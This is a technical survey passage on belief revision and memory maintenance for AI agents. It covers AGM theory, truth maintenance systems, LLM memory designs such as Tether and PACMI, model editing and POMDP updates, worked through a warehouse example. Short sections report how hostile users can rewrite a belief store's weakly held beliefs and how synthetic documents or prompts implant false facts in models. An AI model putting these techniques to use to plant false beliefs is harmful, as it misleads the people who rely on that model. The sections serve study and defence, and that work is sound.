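These postulates apply to the agent's beliefs together with its ordering, because the beliefs alone do not determine the next revision. DP2 has a questionable consequence. Suppose one report states that the cooling and the alarm are both off, and a later one states that the cooling is on. The later report contradicts the earlier one, so DP2 requires the agent to also forget what it learned about the alarm, even though nobody has disputed it.

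Camargo compares several ways of changing the ranks of possible worlds after new information. One method deletes every world in which the new information is false. Camargo prefers a method that keeps those worlds but places them after all the others. It raises the rank of each by one more than the highest rank among the worlds where the information is true, then lowers all ranks by the same amount so that the smallest is 0.

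In the warehouse, suppose that on Friday the engineers discover that their own test instrument was broken and that the sensor had been accurate all week. Starting from Monday's ranks, the preferred method gives:

| World | Monday | After "the sensor is faulty" | After "the sensor was accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor accurate, store cold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor faulty, store cold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
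| Sensor faulty, store warm | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent has returned to its original belief that the store was cold. Under the deleting method, Wednesday's report would have eliminated the only world with an accurate sensor, so Friday's correction would have left no worlds. A record that erases entries when it corrects them has the same weakness.

### Refusing new information

The Success postulate requires an agent to believe any new information it receives, so the agent would accept a forged message that Batch 13 passed its temperature check and add it to the record. Non-prioritized revision operators drop this requirement. Some accept new information only if it is credible enough, and others accept part of it. These operators need a test of credibility from outside the logic.

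In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a belief store of this kind around a fixed language model. The store accepts a user's correction to an existing belief if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75, or if a separate collection of documents supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the old belief and logs the refusal. If it has no belief about a fact, it accepts the user's correction without any test.

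In a test with 60 facts and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the store accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones. The rates were 87.5% for true corrections and 42% for false ones when also counting corrections on facts about which it held no belief. Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user can rewrite any weakly held belief.

The rule can also protect a false belief better than the true one it replaced. An accepted correction enters the store with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the 0.75 threshold. If a user replaces a true belief held at 0.6 with a false one, the correction will succeed, but the next user who tries to restore the true belief will fail unless the documents support them. Darwiche and Pearl's work concerns this kind of problem, where a rule for one revision also sets the starting point for the next.

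### Stores with a logic checker

Even an agent with a good ordering must check whether its beliefs contradict one another. Every new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible worlds, so 200 facts allow about 10⁶⁰ of them. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as co-NP-complete in general. This means it is roughly as hard as proving that no assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given formula, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Approximations can be much faster but may lose the theory's guarantees.

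Modern programs called solvers can still handle many practical cases, and several systems attach one to a language model. *BeliefBank* (2021) stores a model's answers as beliefs and gives them to a weighted solver, which flips beliefs that conflict strongly with the rest. The weights act as an entrenchment ordering. If the model has answered that a swallow is a fish, and this conflicts with enough of the other beliefs, the system changes the answer to "not a fish" and uses that as context for later questions.

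*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) describes a system in which a model answers several related questions about one set of premises. The system translates each answer into logic and checks it against the premises and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own. The model then proposes a repair. The system favors repairs that leave earlier answers alone, so it usually changes or weakens the newest one, whereas Success requires accepting the newest statement. This is sensible here because the newest statement is the model's own conclusion, not an observation.

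The share of question sets with jointly consistent answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94. More frequent "unknown" answers don't explain the increase, since their share stayed between 17% and 19%. But a large improvement was to be expected because the solver enforces the same property that the score measures. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and accuracy on individual questions changed little.

*LogicVault* keeps such a store across a model's separate answers. It translates each response into first-order logic and uses the solver Z3 to check it against all earlier beliefs. When they conflict, it sends the minimal unsatisfiable core back to the model for repair. It reduced contradictions by 78% across six language models and 500 scenarios with related questions, and improved accuracy on three existing reasoning tests.

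The solver check corresponds to the Consistency postulate if the translation into logic is right, but it doesn't select which belief to give up. The core shows a conflict among the laboratory's result, the temperature, the location and the rule. The language model chooses which of them to give up, so any entrenchment ordering is implicit in the model's behavior and might change with the wording of the prompt. *LogicVault* also has a revision module based on AGM for what it calls "genuine world-model updates". If these include changes in the world, as with batches X and Y, AGM is the wrong theory for them.

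More basically, consistency checking misses conflicts that depend on unrecorded assumptions. If the record contains "the store was at 5 °C" but not the assumption that the sensor was accurate, the solver finds no conflict with Wednesday's report of a faulty sensor, because a store with a faulty sensor can still be at 5 °C. Vacuity then requires the agent to keep believing that the batch is fit. The solver can catch the mistake only if the record includes the assumption and its link to the conclusion.

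### A graph memory measured against the postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) compares its system, Kumiho, with the theory in more detail. Kumiho stores each subject as an item with a chain of permanent versions, and a movable tag marks the current one. The belief base is the contents of all tagged versions. To revise an item, the system adds a version, links it to the one it supersedes and moves the tag. To contract, it removes the tag or marks the item as deprecated, which is meant to hide it from the agent but not from an auditor. Because the system keeps the history of the tags, it can answer as-of queries.

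Park argues that these operations satisfy versions of Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality adapted to belief bases, along with Hansson's postulates of Relevance and Core-Retainment. Automated tests found no violations in 49 scenarios, which included ten rapid revisions of one item, long chains of dependencies, and near-identical names such as "color" and "colour".

Park leaves Superexpansion and Subexpansion open because they would require an entrenchment ordering, and no single way of ranking beliefs seems right. Ranking by recency favors new beliefs even when the evidence for them is poor. Ranking by the number of dependent conclusions favors well-connected beliefs even when the connections are weak. Ranking by confidence depends on how well the language model assigned the scores. Park suggests using different criteria for different kinds of belief: recency for a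 user's preferences, evidence for facts, and confidence for inferences.

Park deliberately rejects Recovery. Giving up a belief and then re-adding it creates a new version containing only that belief. Anyone who wants the old state back can move the tag to the earlier version, and the history records that decision.

The proofs establish less than the list of postulates suggests. Park's main example is a client who prefers warm colors and then says, "Actually, I prefer cool tones now." In the simple logic Park uses, any two distinct basic statements are independent, so "warm tones" and "cool tones" do not contradict each other. This makes Consistency easy to prove, but it also means that Vacuity requires the system to keep both statements. Instead, the system replaces the first with the second. Elsewhere Park treats a similar change, from blue to black as a favorite color, as a contradiction.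 That would allow the replacement but remove the basis for the Consistency proof. Either way, the example is an update to follow a change in the world, because the old entry was true when the agent wrote it and the client then changed their mind.

The argument for Relevance has a similar gap. The postulate allows the system to remove a statement only if it helped to imply the one being given up. As Park writes it, Relevance is identical to Core-Retainment, while Hansson's version is stronger. Suppose one version of an item contains both "the cooling is on" and "the door is shut". Contracting the first statement removes the whole version, including the second statement, even though the second implies nothing about the cooling. Park treats being stored together as the necessary connection, but Hansson's condition is about implication. The proof works if each item contains a single belief, an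 option the system supports.

Contraction also removes only explicitly stored statements. If the system removes "Batch 12 is fit" but keeps the temperature entry and the 8 °C rule, that statement still follows from the two remaining entries. Park accepts this to avoid computing consequences. The database never draws inferences, but a language model that reads those entries could easily infer that the batch is fit.

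A trial of the running system showed that a correct belief base does not guarantee correct retrieval. A user gave blue as a favorite color on February 5 and changed it to black two days later. The system moved the tag as intended, but a later search returned both versions and ranked blue first, with a score of 4.70 to black's 3.27. To resolve the conflict, the agent had to rely on an instruction in its prompt to prefer the newer memory. With a shipment, the same error would rank "Batch 12 is fit" above its retraction, and the model would have to notice the dates.

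### Changing the weights instead

A developer who finds that a language model has a fact wrong can also change the model itself. In model editing, a program adjusts the weights, often with a few steps of training, until a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" produces the new answer. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe twelve problems with this approach and argue that researchers have treated it as belief revision without a clear standard for how the model's other answers should change.

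Some of these problems apply to belief revision in general. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both have some other nationality. The same question arises with an explicit record, although the record can store just the statement that they are compatriots and leave their nationality open.

Other problems are specific to editing a model's weights. An edit is usually a prompt and a desired answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or evidence. Developers want models to accept authoritative corrections and resist false ones, but the edit contains nothing to tell them apart. Confidence is also hard to edit, because a model can express it through the probability it gives an answer or by writing "I am 80% sure", and changing one may not change the other. A model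 also may not have a single set of beliefs to edit. Some researchers think language models simulate the many authors of their training text, in which case an edit might change only what one simulated author believes.

The most fundamental of these problems is that models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, a task that never requires them to revise a belief. There is therefore little reason to expect a few more steps of similar training to revise their beliefs rationally. Hase and colleagues do mention some contrary evidence that, during further training, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

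Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world in which, for example, people who studied at a certain school of architecture were likely to be architects. Because they had set the rules, they had a precise standard: they could calculate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently diverged from these, and edits carried over poorly to related facts. One explanation, from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), is that methods that look for the least effort needed to produce a target answer encourage shortcuts that have little to do with the answer's meaning.

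One reply is that training is already a form of belief revision. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) studies binary networks, a restricted class of neural networks whose contents translate into belief sets. It shows that revisions and contractions compatible with both the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates can model the successive changes during training. This connects weight changes to the theory of belief revision, but it doesn't supply the missing standard, because the postulates permit many different results and binary networks are far simpler than language models.

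Developers can also use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that all assume the new fact, rather than on a single prompt and answer. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), the strength of the resulting belief depended mainly on how directly the documents asserted the fact and how consistent they were with one another. How credible they seemed made little difference. Synthetic documents supply the context that ordinary edits lack, but they do not solve the problem of sources, since a rational agent should learn less from a document it has reason to distrust.

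Models can believe facts less firmly when those facts are kept outside the weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact with models that received the fact in the prompt. Training models to treat such prompts as true produced a stronger belief than prompting alone, but it was still weaker than a belief trained into the weights, and models gave it up when a user pushed back over several turns. This result may not apply to Batch 12, because the false facts contradicted what the models had learned earlier, and no model has learned anything about Batch 12.

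## Recording reasons so that conclusions fall with their support

To withdraw the temperature entry on Wednesday, the agent needs a record that the entry came from the discredited sensor, which a consistency check does not provide. In his 1978 master's thesis at MIT, Jon Doyle designed a program to keep such records, and he published it in 1979 as the truth maintenance system. A larger program draws conclusions, while the truth maintenance system, a separate module, stores the reasons for them and determines which conclusions are still supported. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) considers this division of labor the seminal idea, more than any particular mechanism inside the module.

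### Nodes, justifications and a discredited sensor

The module holds nodes and justifications. Each node stands for a statement, and is IN if the program currently believes the statement and OUT if it does not. OUT is weaker than "false", since a statement and its opposite can both be OUT. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified description of the 1979 system, in which a justification consists of an IN list of nodes, an OUT list of nodes, and a conclusion. The conclusion must be IN if every node on the IN list is IN and every node on the OUT list is OUT.

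A justification with two empty lists makes its conclusion a premise, which holds unconditionally. A justification with something on its OUT list expresses a default, such as "take the sensor to be accurate unless there is reason to think it faulty". The warehouse agent's reasoning about Batch 12 looks like this:

| Node | IN list | OUT list | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: the sensor reported 5 °C | Empty | Empty | IN | IN |
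| Rule: stock kept below 8 °C is fit | Empty | Empty | IN | IN |
| Faulty: the sensor is faulty | No justification until Wednesday | | OUT | IN |
| Accurate: the sensor is accurate | Empty | Faulty | IN | OUT |
| Cold: the store is at 5 °C | Reading, Accurate | Empty | IN | OUT |
| Fit: Batch 12 is fit | Cold, Rule | Empty | IN | OUT |
| Unfit: Batch 12 is unfit | No justification | | OUT | OUT |

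On Wednesday the engineers' report makes Faulty a premise, so Faulty comes IN. The only justification for Accurate requires Faulty to be OUT, so Accurate goes OUT. Cold then loses its justification and goes OUT, and so does Fit. Reading stays IN because the sensor did report 5 °C. Unfit stays OUT because nobody has given a reason to believe it, so the agent retracts Fit without concluding Unfit. The same pass updates the beliefs about every other batch that the agent cleared because of that sensor.

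If the engineers withdraw their report on Friday, the program deletes the justification for Faulty. The other justifications remain, so Accurate, Cold and Fit come back IN without the agent deriving them again.

A correct set of labels must meet two conditions. If a justification's requirements are met, its conclusion must be IN, and every IN node must have a noncircular argument from premises and defaults. The second condition matters if, for example, the agent infers the packaging's temperature from the store's and can also infer the store's from the packaging's. After the sensor fails, each belief would still have a justification in the other. A program can avoid this by treating every node that depends on the change as undecided, then restoring only those it can justify starting from nodes outside that group.

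Some sets of justifications allow more than one labeling. If the agent plans to ship from bay A unless it is shipping from bay B, and from bay B unless it is shipping from bay A, either plan can be IN. A statement whose only justification is its own absence has no acceptable labeling. When several labelings are possible, Doyle's system looks for the one closest to the current labeling, but only approximately, because the exact calculation is slow.

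### Tracing a contradiction to an assumption

The module attaches no meaning to its nodes. Fit and Unfit could both be IN, and the module would detect no problem unless the larger program had declared that combination a contradiction. Doyle complains that many accounts wrongly say the system keeps beliefs consistent. Doyle (1983) had already called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name".

Suppose the engineers have reported nothing, but a laboratory finds Batch 12 spoiled. The program enters Unfit as a premise and adds a node, Contradiction, with Fit and Unfit on its IN list. Contradiction comes IN, which starts a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking. The procedure traces the justifications back through Fit and Cold to find assumptions, which are nodes that are IN because something else is OUT. The only one is Accurate. To make Accurate go OUT, the procedure gives Faulty,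 the node on its OUT list, a new justification based on Reading, Rule and Unfit. Once Faulty is IN, Accurate, Cold, Fit and Contradiction all go OUT. A reader can also see why the agent believes the sensor is faulty, since the new justification cites the laboratory's result.

The procedure never removes a premise. If a programmer had entered "the sensor is accurate" as a premise, the contradiction would have stayed IN. If the agent had instead assumed both that the sensor was accurate and that the batch was in the store the whole time, the justifications would not have determined which assumption to give up, so the agent would again have needed something like an entrenchment ordering.

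### Labels made of assumptions

Doyle's system keeps one labeling at a time. To find out what would follow if the sensor were wrong, the program has to relabel the nodes, read the result and then restore the original labels. The system in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) instead stores each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. De Kleer had been writing programs that locate faults in electronic circuits. These programs assume that each component works, but in a faulty circuit at least one of these assumptions is false, so the programs have to compare predictions that contradict each other.

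Imagine the warehouse installs a second thermometer, which also read 5 °C on Monday. The agent makes two assumptions: that the sensor is accurate, and that the second thermometer is accurate. Either is enough to conclude that the store was cold and, with the 8 °C rule, that the batch is fit. The label of "Batch 12 is fit" is therefore

{{sensor}, {second thermometer}}

The outer braces contain the alternatives, and each inner set lists assumptions that must all hold. A statement holds if at least one inner set contains only assumptions the agent still accepts. On Wednesday the agent stops accepting "sensor" but still accepts "second thermometer", so the conclusion still holds. If it stops accepting both, the conclusion is unsupported. The labels don't change, and the program only has to compare sets.

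To label a conclusion that needs two supporting statements, the program joins each set in one label with each set in the other. Suppose the batch is fit only if the store was cold and the seal is intact, and the agent knows about the seal only from a door camera. Joining {{sensor}, {second thermometer}} with {{camera}} gives

{{sensor, camera}, {second thermometer, camera}}

This label shows that the conclusion still holds if one thermometer fails, but not if the camera fails. A manager could use it to find weak points before shipping anything. The label would be misleading, though, if the engineers had calibrated both thermometers against the same reference instrument and nobody had recorded this. The assumption that the instrument is accurate belongs in both sets, and leaving it out makes the two readings look more independent than they are.

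The program then drops from the label any set that contains another set in the same label, because the smaller set is enough to support the conclusion. It also drops any set that contains a nogood, de Kleer's term for a combination of assumptions known to lead to a contradiction. If the sensor reads 5 °C while the second thermometer reads 11 °C, then {sensor, second thermometer} is a nogood. "The store is at 5 °C" keeps the label {{sensor}}, and "the store is at 11 °C" keeps {{second thermometer}}. The agent can keep both conclusions while it investigates, and loses only conclusions that depend on both instruments being right.

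Recorded nogoods also save work. In one of de Kleer's puzzles, with three two-way choices, trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming calculations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14, and a program can easily avoid eight of those, partly by remembering earlier results and contradictions.

The labels can become very large. If an agent has two temperature readings for each of 20 hours, it might treat the accuracy of each reading as a separate assumption. Concluding that the store stayed cold throughout requires one good reading per hour, so the conclusion's label has 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, and none of them contains another. McAllester points out that the method can take exponential time and space even when the rules are simple and contain no cycles. McAllester also describes a faster method, which takes time proportional to the total size of the rules but can miss conclusions that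 depend on combining several rules. For example, if one rule says that the batch stayed cold if it was in bay A, and another says that it stayed cold if it was anywhere else, the faster method does not conclude that the batch stayed cold.

De Kleer's method is still attractive when labels stay small, because queries are then fast and the smallest sets of assumptions are often what someone diagnosing a fault needs. Label size also depends on how finely a designer divides the assumptions. If the agent makes a single assumption for each thermometer, that it is accurate throughout the 20 hours, the million sets shrink to two.

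### Whether a belief may outlive its reasons

Truth maintenance follows the foundations side of a philosophical dispute over when an agent should keep a belief. According to foundations theories, a rational agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, and should drop the belief when the last reason fails. According to coherence theories, the agent may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, and should change its beliefs as little as possible when it learns something new. AGM is the standard formal example of the coherence approach.

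Doyle summarizes the objections that the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors raised against foundations theories. One is that, in psychological experiments, people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs. Harman also objected that foundations theories make agents give up too many beliefs. Gärdenfors argued that storing reasons takes a lot of resources and is unnecessary, because one can sometimes reconstruct them from the entrenchment ordering.

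Doyle replies that the two approaches differ less than their advocates suppose. A truth maintenance system is also designed to change as little as possible, both when it relabels nodes and when it chooses an assumption to defeat. An entrenchment ordering detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to keep up to date as the reasons themselves.

The psychological objection has little force against a database, which can store reasons a person would forget. Harman's point is harder to dismiss. Even given what the agent learned on Wednesday, the store may well have been cold on Monday, because the cooling was running. An agent that drops the temperature entry ignores this. A defender of foundations theories can answer that "the cooling is running" is a reason the agent should also have recorded. But then how well the method works depends on how complete the list of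 reasons is.

If a warehouse imports 10,000 entries from an earlier system that stored no reasons, a strict foundations rule would discard all of them. Entering them as premises would keep them, but then no later discovery could overturn them. One compromise is to make each entry depend on an explicit assumption that the earlier system was reliable, and someone can withdraw that assumption later.

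### Asking a language model to reconsider

An agent that doesn't record reasons could still tell its language model that some evidence no longer counts and prompt it for a new answer. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and every model correctly chooses B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again.

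The models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score and the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when B also had the highest score and the answer should stay the same. In the second case, B is like a batch with two thermometers, because one source of support is gone but the other is still sufficient. In their written reasoning, some models ruled B out altogether once the priority was gone and compared only the other two candidates, as if losing a reason to choose B were a reason against B.

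Letting the models write a short explanation before answering raised accuracy in the unchanged cases to 74.5%. In a smaller test with five models, telling them to review the remaining evidence improved results by 8.6 percentage points on this task, but by an average of only 3.2 across four tasks. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on the kind of task used for training and much less on others. The models also tended to abandon good answers in two tests of logical inference. In a test about tracking changing situations, however, models answering directly did slightly worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same.

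These models are small by current standards, and the largest models may handle such short examples well. Recording reasons doesn't depend on that ability, because ordinary software can check whether a conclusion still has any support.

### Tether

Agents built on language models face a harder version of the problem because information that undermines a conclusion may arrive long after the conclusion and not mention it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied agents that publish software and other objects to online registries. An agent should check that an object passes verification before publishing it. The check takes time or money, so the agent saves the result for later.

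In one simulated history, a library called grouse uses a model called aspen, which is signed with a key called onyx. All three pass verification in the first session. In session 23, the user mentions that someone has revoked onyx, without naming anything that depends on it. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The agent's memory still contains the verdict that grouse passed, which was true when the agent saved it, so the agent publishes a library that would now fail verification.

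Reading memory more carefully cannot always prevent this, because an agent usually sees only the few stored items that a search retrieves. Suppose two memories are identical except that one also records that onyx was revoked. If the search returns the same items from both and none mentions the key, a model has no basis for deciding differently. It will either publish in both cases, which is wrong if onyx was revoked, or hold back in both, which is wrong if it was not. To be right in both, it has to run the check that memory was meant to make unnecessary.

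Tether, the system that Wang and colleagues built, relies on the dependencies usually being in view when the agent reaches a verdict. The writer, a language model that saves entries after each session, lists the exact versions each verdict derives from. Before the agent reads a verdict, ordinary software follows these links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on has failed or is unsettled, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, the agent receives the verdict as "null", meaning that no conclusion currently stands. This corresponds to OUT in Doyle's system. Tether never changes a pass to a fail, and it recalculates the status at every read instead of saving it. The calculation takes about 0.07 milliseconds and doesn't call a language model.

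To test it, the group built FALLOUT, a generator of simulated histories in software, research and manufacturing. A language model plays the user without being told what the experiment is about, and every memory system gets the same histories. Failures arrive at least five sessions after the verdicts they undermine. The main dataset has 720 requests about 2,903 objects. The table covers objects that fail because something upstream failed, and gives the number of checks per object across the whole dataset. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna acted as both writer and agent.

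| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None; verify everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no dependencies | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti (facts in a graph, with dates) | 9% | 0.83 |
| Discard all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The agent published 844 of 1,364 such objects with separate facts and 4 with Tether. Tether needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything, but the savings come from objects that no failure has touched, so they would shrink if most things had broken. With separate facts, the agent published 55% of objects one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. Even when it saw a record of the failure, it published 199 of the 318 objects that it judged without a check. When both the writer and the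 agent could see the whole store, the agent still published 25%.

Much of the safety of A-Mem and Graphiti came from the agent re-checking almost everything. Discarding every earlier verdict after any failure is as safe as Tether for these objects, but it needs 32% more checks. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the same waste. Two projects feed a joint release, and someone invalidates the audit receipt for one of them. Correcting only the receipt reduces the expected loss from 1/4 to zero, while resetting both projects reduces it only to 1/8, because half the time the reset repeats work that was already complete.

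Tether works best when its software handles the dependencies without showing them to the agent. When the agent was given the upstream records to reason about, the share of failing objects that were published rose from 0.3% to 2.6%. Saving the withdrawn verdicts back into the store also raised the share, from the same 0.3% to 2.0%, because later writers then read values that no session had stated and missed more of the original failures.

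#### When the dependencies are missing

In the main dataset, users state each dependency in the same message that asks for the verdict, and the writer captured 99.8% of them. In a variant called FALLOUT-Split, the dependencies can arrive in a separate session. When they came before the verdict, the writer captured 84% of them, and the agent published 9.4% of the failing objects downstream. When they came afterwards, the writer captured 65.8%, and the agent published 22.1% of the failing objects. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain of dependencies was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

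Long chains make missing links worse. If each link has an independent probability p of being absent, the probability that a chain of d links is broken somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

If 10% of links are missing, a chain of three links is broken 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues deleted links at random and found that unsafe publications rose roughly as this calculation predicts. Adding false links mainly caused unnecessary checks, so a designer who is unsure whether one entry depends on another should usually record the link.

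The writer must also notice the failure. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model, missed 22% of failures that users mentioned in passing. When Qwen was both writer and agent, Tether reduced unsafe downstream publications from 78% to 30%, but did worse than separate facts on the objects that had themselves failed (24% against 9%). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a more capable writer, the downstream rate was 0.6%.

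Tether's rule about newer versions withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts about objects that still passed. Checking again doesn't fix this, because the newer version is still there at the next read. But the rule also compensated for a weak writer when the researchers replayed 24 real security advisories for the programming language Go. When users mentioned an advisory only in passing, Tether published two thirds of the directly affected versions, the same as separate facts. It published none of the objects that depended on them, but only because the store already mentioned a newer version. Without the rule, it would have published 54% of those objects. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that must never publish a failing object should still verify everything when its dependencies are incomplete.

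### Dependencies supplied by hand or found later

Other systems from 2026 get their dependencies in different ways. A group that overlaps with Tether's, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, explicitly calls its design a truth maintenance system for natural-language memory. PACMI replaces IN and OUT with four states: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. If a hotel sells out, the entry that it has rooms becomes superseded. A claim that this entry supports becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". The text of all three stays in the store, so the agent can still answer questions about what it used to believe. (The sold-out hotel is an update, but the claim that relied on the old entry needs another look all the same.)

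PACMI had the highest accuracy on its authors' own benchmark of 100 cases and 300 questions. But human annotators supplied all the dependencies, and every case had the same two-step chain. The correct states followed mechanically from those dependencies, so, as the authors acknowledge, the scores for tracing effects test whether the software works as designed. Without that tracing, PACMI gave 11 wrong answers instead of 3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

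*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for dependencies when an agent needs its memory, in this case when it returns to a team that has changed the plan in its absence. If a teammate has replaced a booking and recorded the replacement, software can follow that link. Implicit dependencies are harder to find. A change of destination, for example, makes a saved train recommendation useless even if nobody mentions the train again. To catch these, TRACE scans everything that happened during the absence for events that might undermine each saved item, then has a model judge each pairing of event and item. Items that survive must also pass checks of authorization, time, relevance and source. If the remaining items do not cover the agent's open obligations, TRACE starts the agent afresh or blocks its return.

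On a test of implicit changes, TRACE improved overall accuracy over the best of five simpler policies by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the model, while using a little over twice as many tokens. It did not consistently help when the replacements were explicit. CUPMem, a system that works out the consequences of each change when it writes to memory, scored 80.6% on a subset of the implicit cases, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. If an agent reads a record often, doing this work once at writing time may use fewer tokens overall.

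*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversations. A language model classifies each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing something, proposing a hypothesis or revising a claim. Ordinary software then updates a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. Before accepting a new statement, the system follows the links back from the matching claim and checks that every claim it reaches still stands. This takes time proportional to the size of the map. When a premise is withdrawn, the system follows the links forwards to find exactly which recorded conclusions depend on it. This search takes less than a microsecond after 2,000 turns.

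One test presented a long stream of facts, with later facts replacing more than a third of them, and asked for current values. With the benchmark's own structured updates, the verifier raised accuracy on single-step questions from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. It still beat ordinary retrieval when GPT-4o had to extract every update from raw text. However, questions about current values mostly test whether a system knows which facts have been replaced, and are a weaker test of how well it follows long chains of reasons. The mathematical guarantee for withdrawals covers only recorded dependencies, not links that the language model overlooked.

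These designs differ in how they would handle the warehouse's second thermometer. De Kleer's labels keep "Batch 12 is fit" when the sensor fails, because they store alternative grounds separately. Tether keeps a single list for each verdict and withdraws the verdict if anything on the list fails. That is correct for software that needs all of its components, but here it would cause an unnecessary check. PACMI would mark the entry "needs verification" for the same reason. The verifier by He and colleagues can store two separate arguments for the batch's fitness, one per thermometer, so that one still holds if the other fails. However, it would reject a new statement that the batch is fit if it matched that statement to the failed argument.

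## Recording how likely each state is

A second thermometer gives the agent another argument that Batch 12 is fit. A truth maintenance system can record whether each argument still holds, but not how strong it is. A working sensor sometimes gives a wrong reading, and the cooling may have failed since the last one. The agent needs to estimate the remaining risk to decide whether it is low enough to ship the batch.

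The usual framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent acting in a world whose state it cannot see directly. It consists of:

- a set of possible world states, a set of actions and a set of observations
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
- an observation model Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when the action has led to s′
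- a reward for each action in each state, with a discount that makes later rewards count for less
- a starting probability for each state

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The transition model is a world model. The belief state assigns each state s a probability, b(s), based on everything the agent has observed and done.

### Predict, correct, normalize

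Suppose the agent has a belief state b, takes action a and then observes o. It first predicts where the action has left the world. Since the world could have reached s′ from any earlier state s, the agent multiplies the probability of each s by the chance of moving from there to s′, and adds up the results:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then corrects the prediction using the observation. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of s′ is proportional to its predicted probability times the chance of observing o in that state. These products rarely add up to 1, so the agent normalizes them by dividing each by their total:

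b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) b̄(x)

The new belief state b′ is the starting point for the next round. Prediction is the probabilistic counterpart of an update, since it moves each possible world forward separately. Correction is closer to revision, because it concerns a single situation and gives more weight to the worlds that fit the new observation.

In the warehouse, let the store have two possible states, cold and too warm, with a prior chance of 0.05 that it is too warm. The sensor reports "cold" with probability 0.95 if the store is cold and 0.10 if it is too warm. After one "cold" report, the probability that the store is too warm is

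(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0055

An hour passes, with a 1% chance that the cooling fails and leaves a cold store too warm. If a store that is already too warm stays that way, the prediction step gives

0.0055 + 0.9945 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0155

The risk has nearly tripled without any bad news, simply because the reading is an hour old. The sensor then reports "cold" again. If its errors are independent of each other, the new probability is

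(0.0155 × 0.10) / (0.0155 × 0.10 + 0.9845 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0017

Suppose shipping from a store that is too warm costs 200 times as much as holding the batch for another hour. The agent should then ship only if the probability that the store is too warm is below 1/200, or 0.005. It should wait after the first report, when that probability is 0.0055, and ship after the second.

The prediction step is easy to leave out by mistake. The first published version of the algorithm in *Belief-State Engine* omitted the step, and the current version notes the error. In the warehouse, an agent that skipped this step would carry 0.0055 unchanged through the hour and end at about 0.0006, roughly a third of the correct risk.

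### When the belief state can replace the history

Two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next, whatever the agent does. The belief state is therefore a sufficient summary for an agent that wants the highest expected reward, because the agent can discard the history without reducing that reward. *Belief-State Engine* also proves a converse, that any summary an agent can update step by step must contain at least the information in the belief state if it predicts the state and the next observation as well as the full history does.

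The engine uses ordinary software to calculate the probabilities, and the language model chooses an action based only on those probabilities and a fixed description of the task. The model isn't given the history because two histories that justify the same belief state can differ in wording or order, and a language model may respond to those differences.

The guarantee holds only if the transition and observation models are correct and the state includes everything that matters for the future. Medicine that spent six hours at 12 °C may be spoiled even after the store has cooled down again, so the state must include the time the stock has spent too warm as well as the current temperature.

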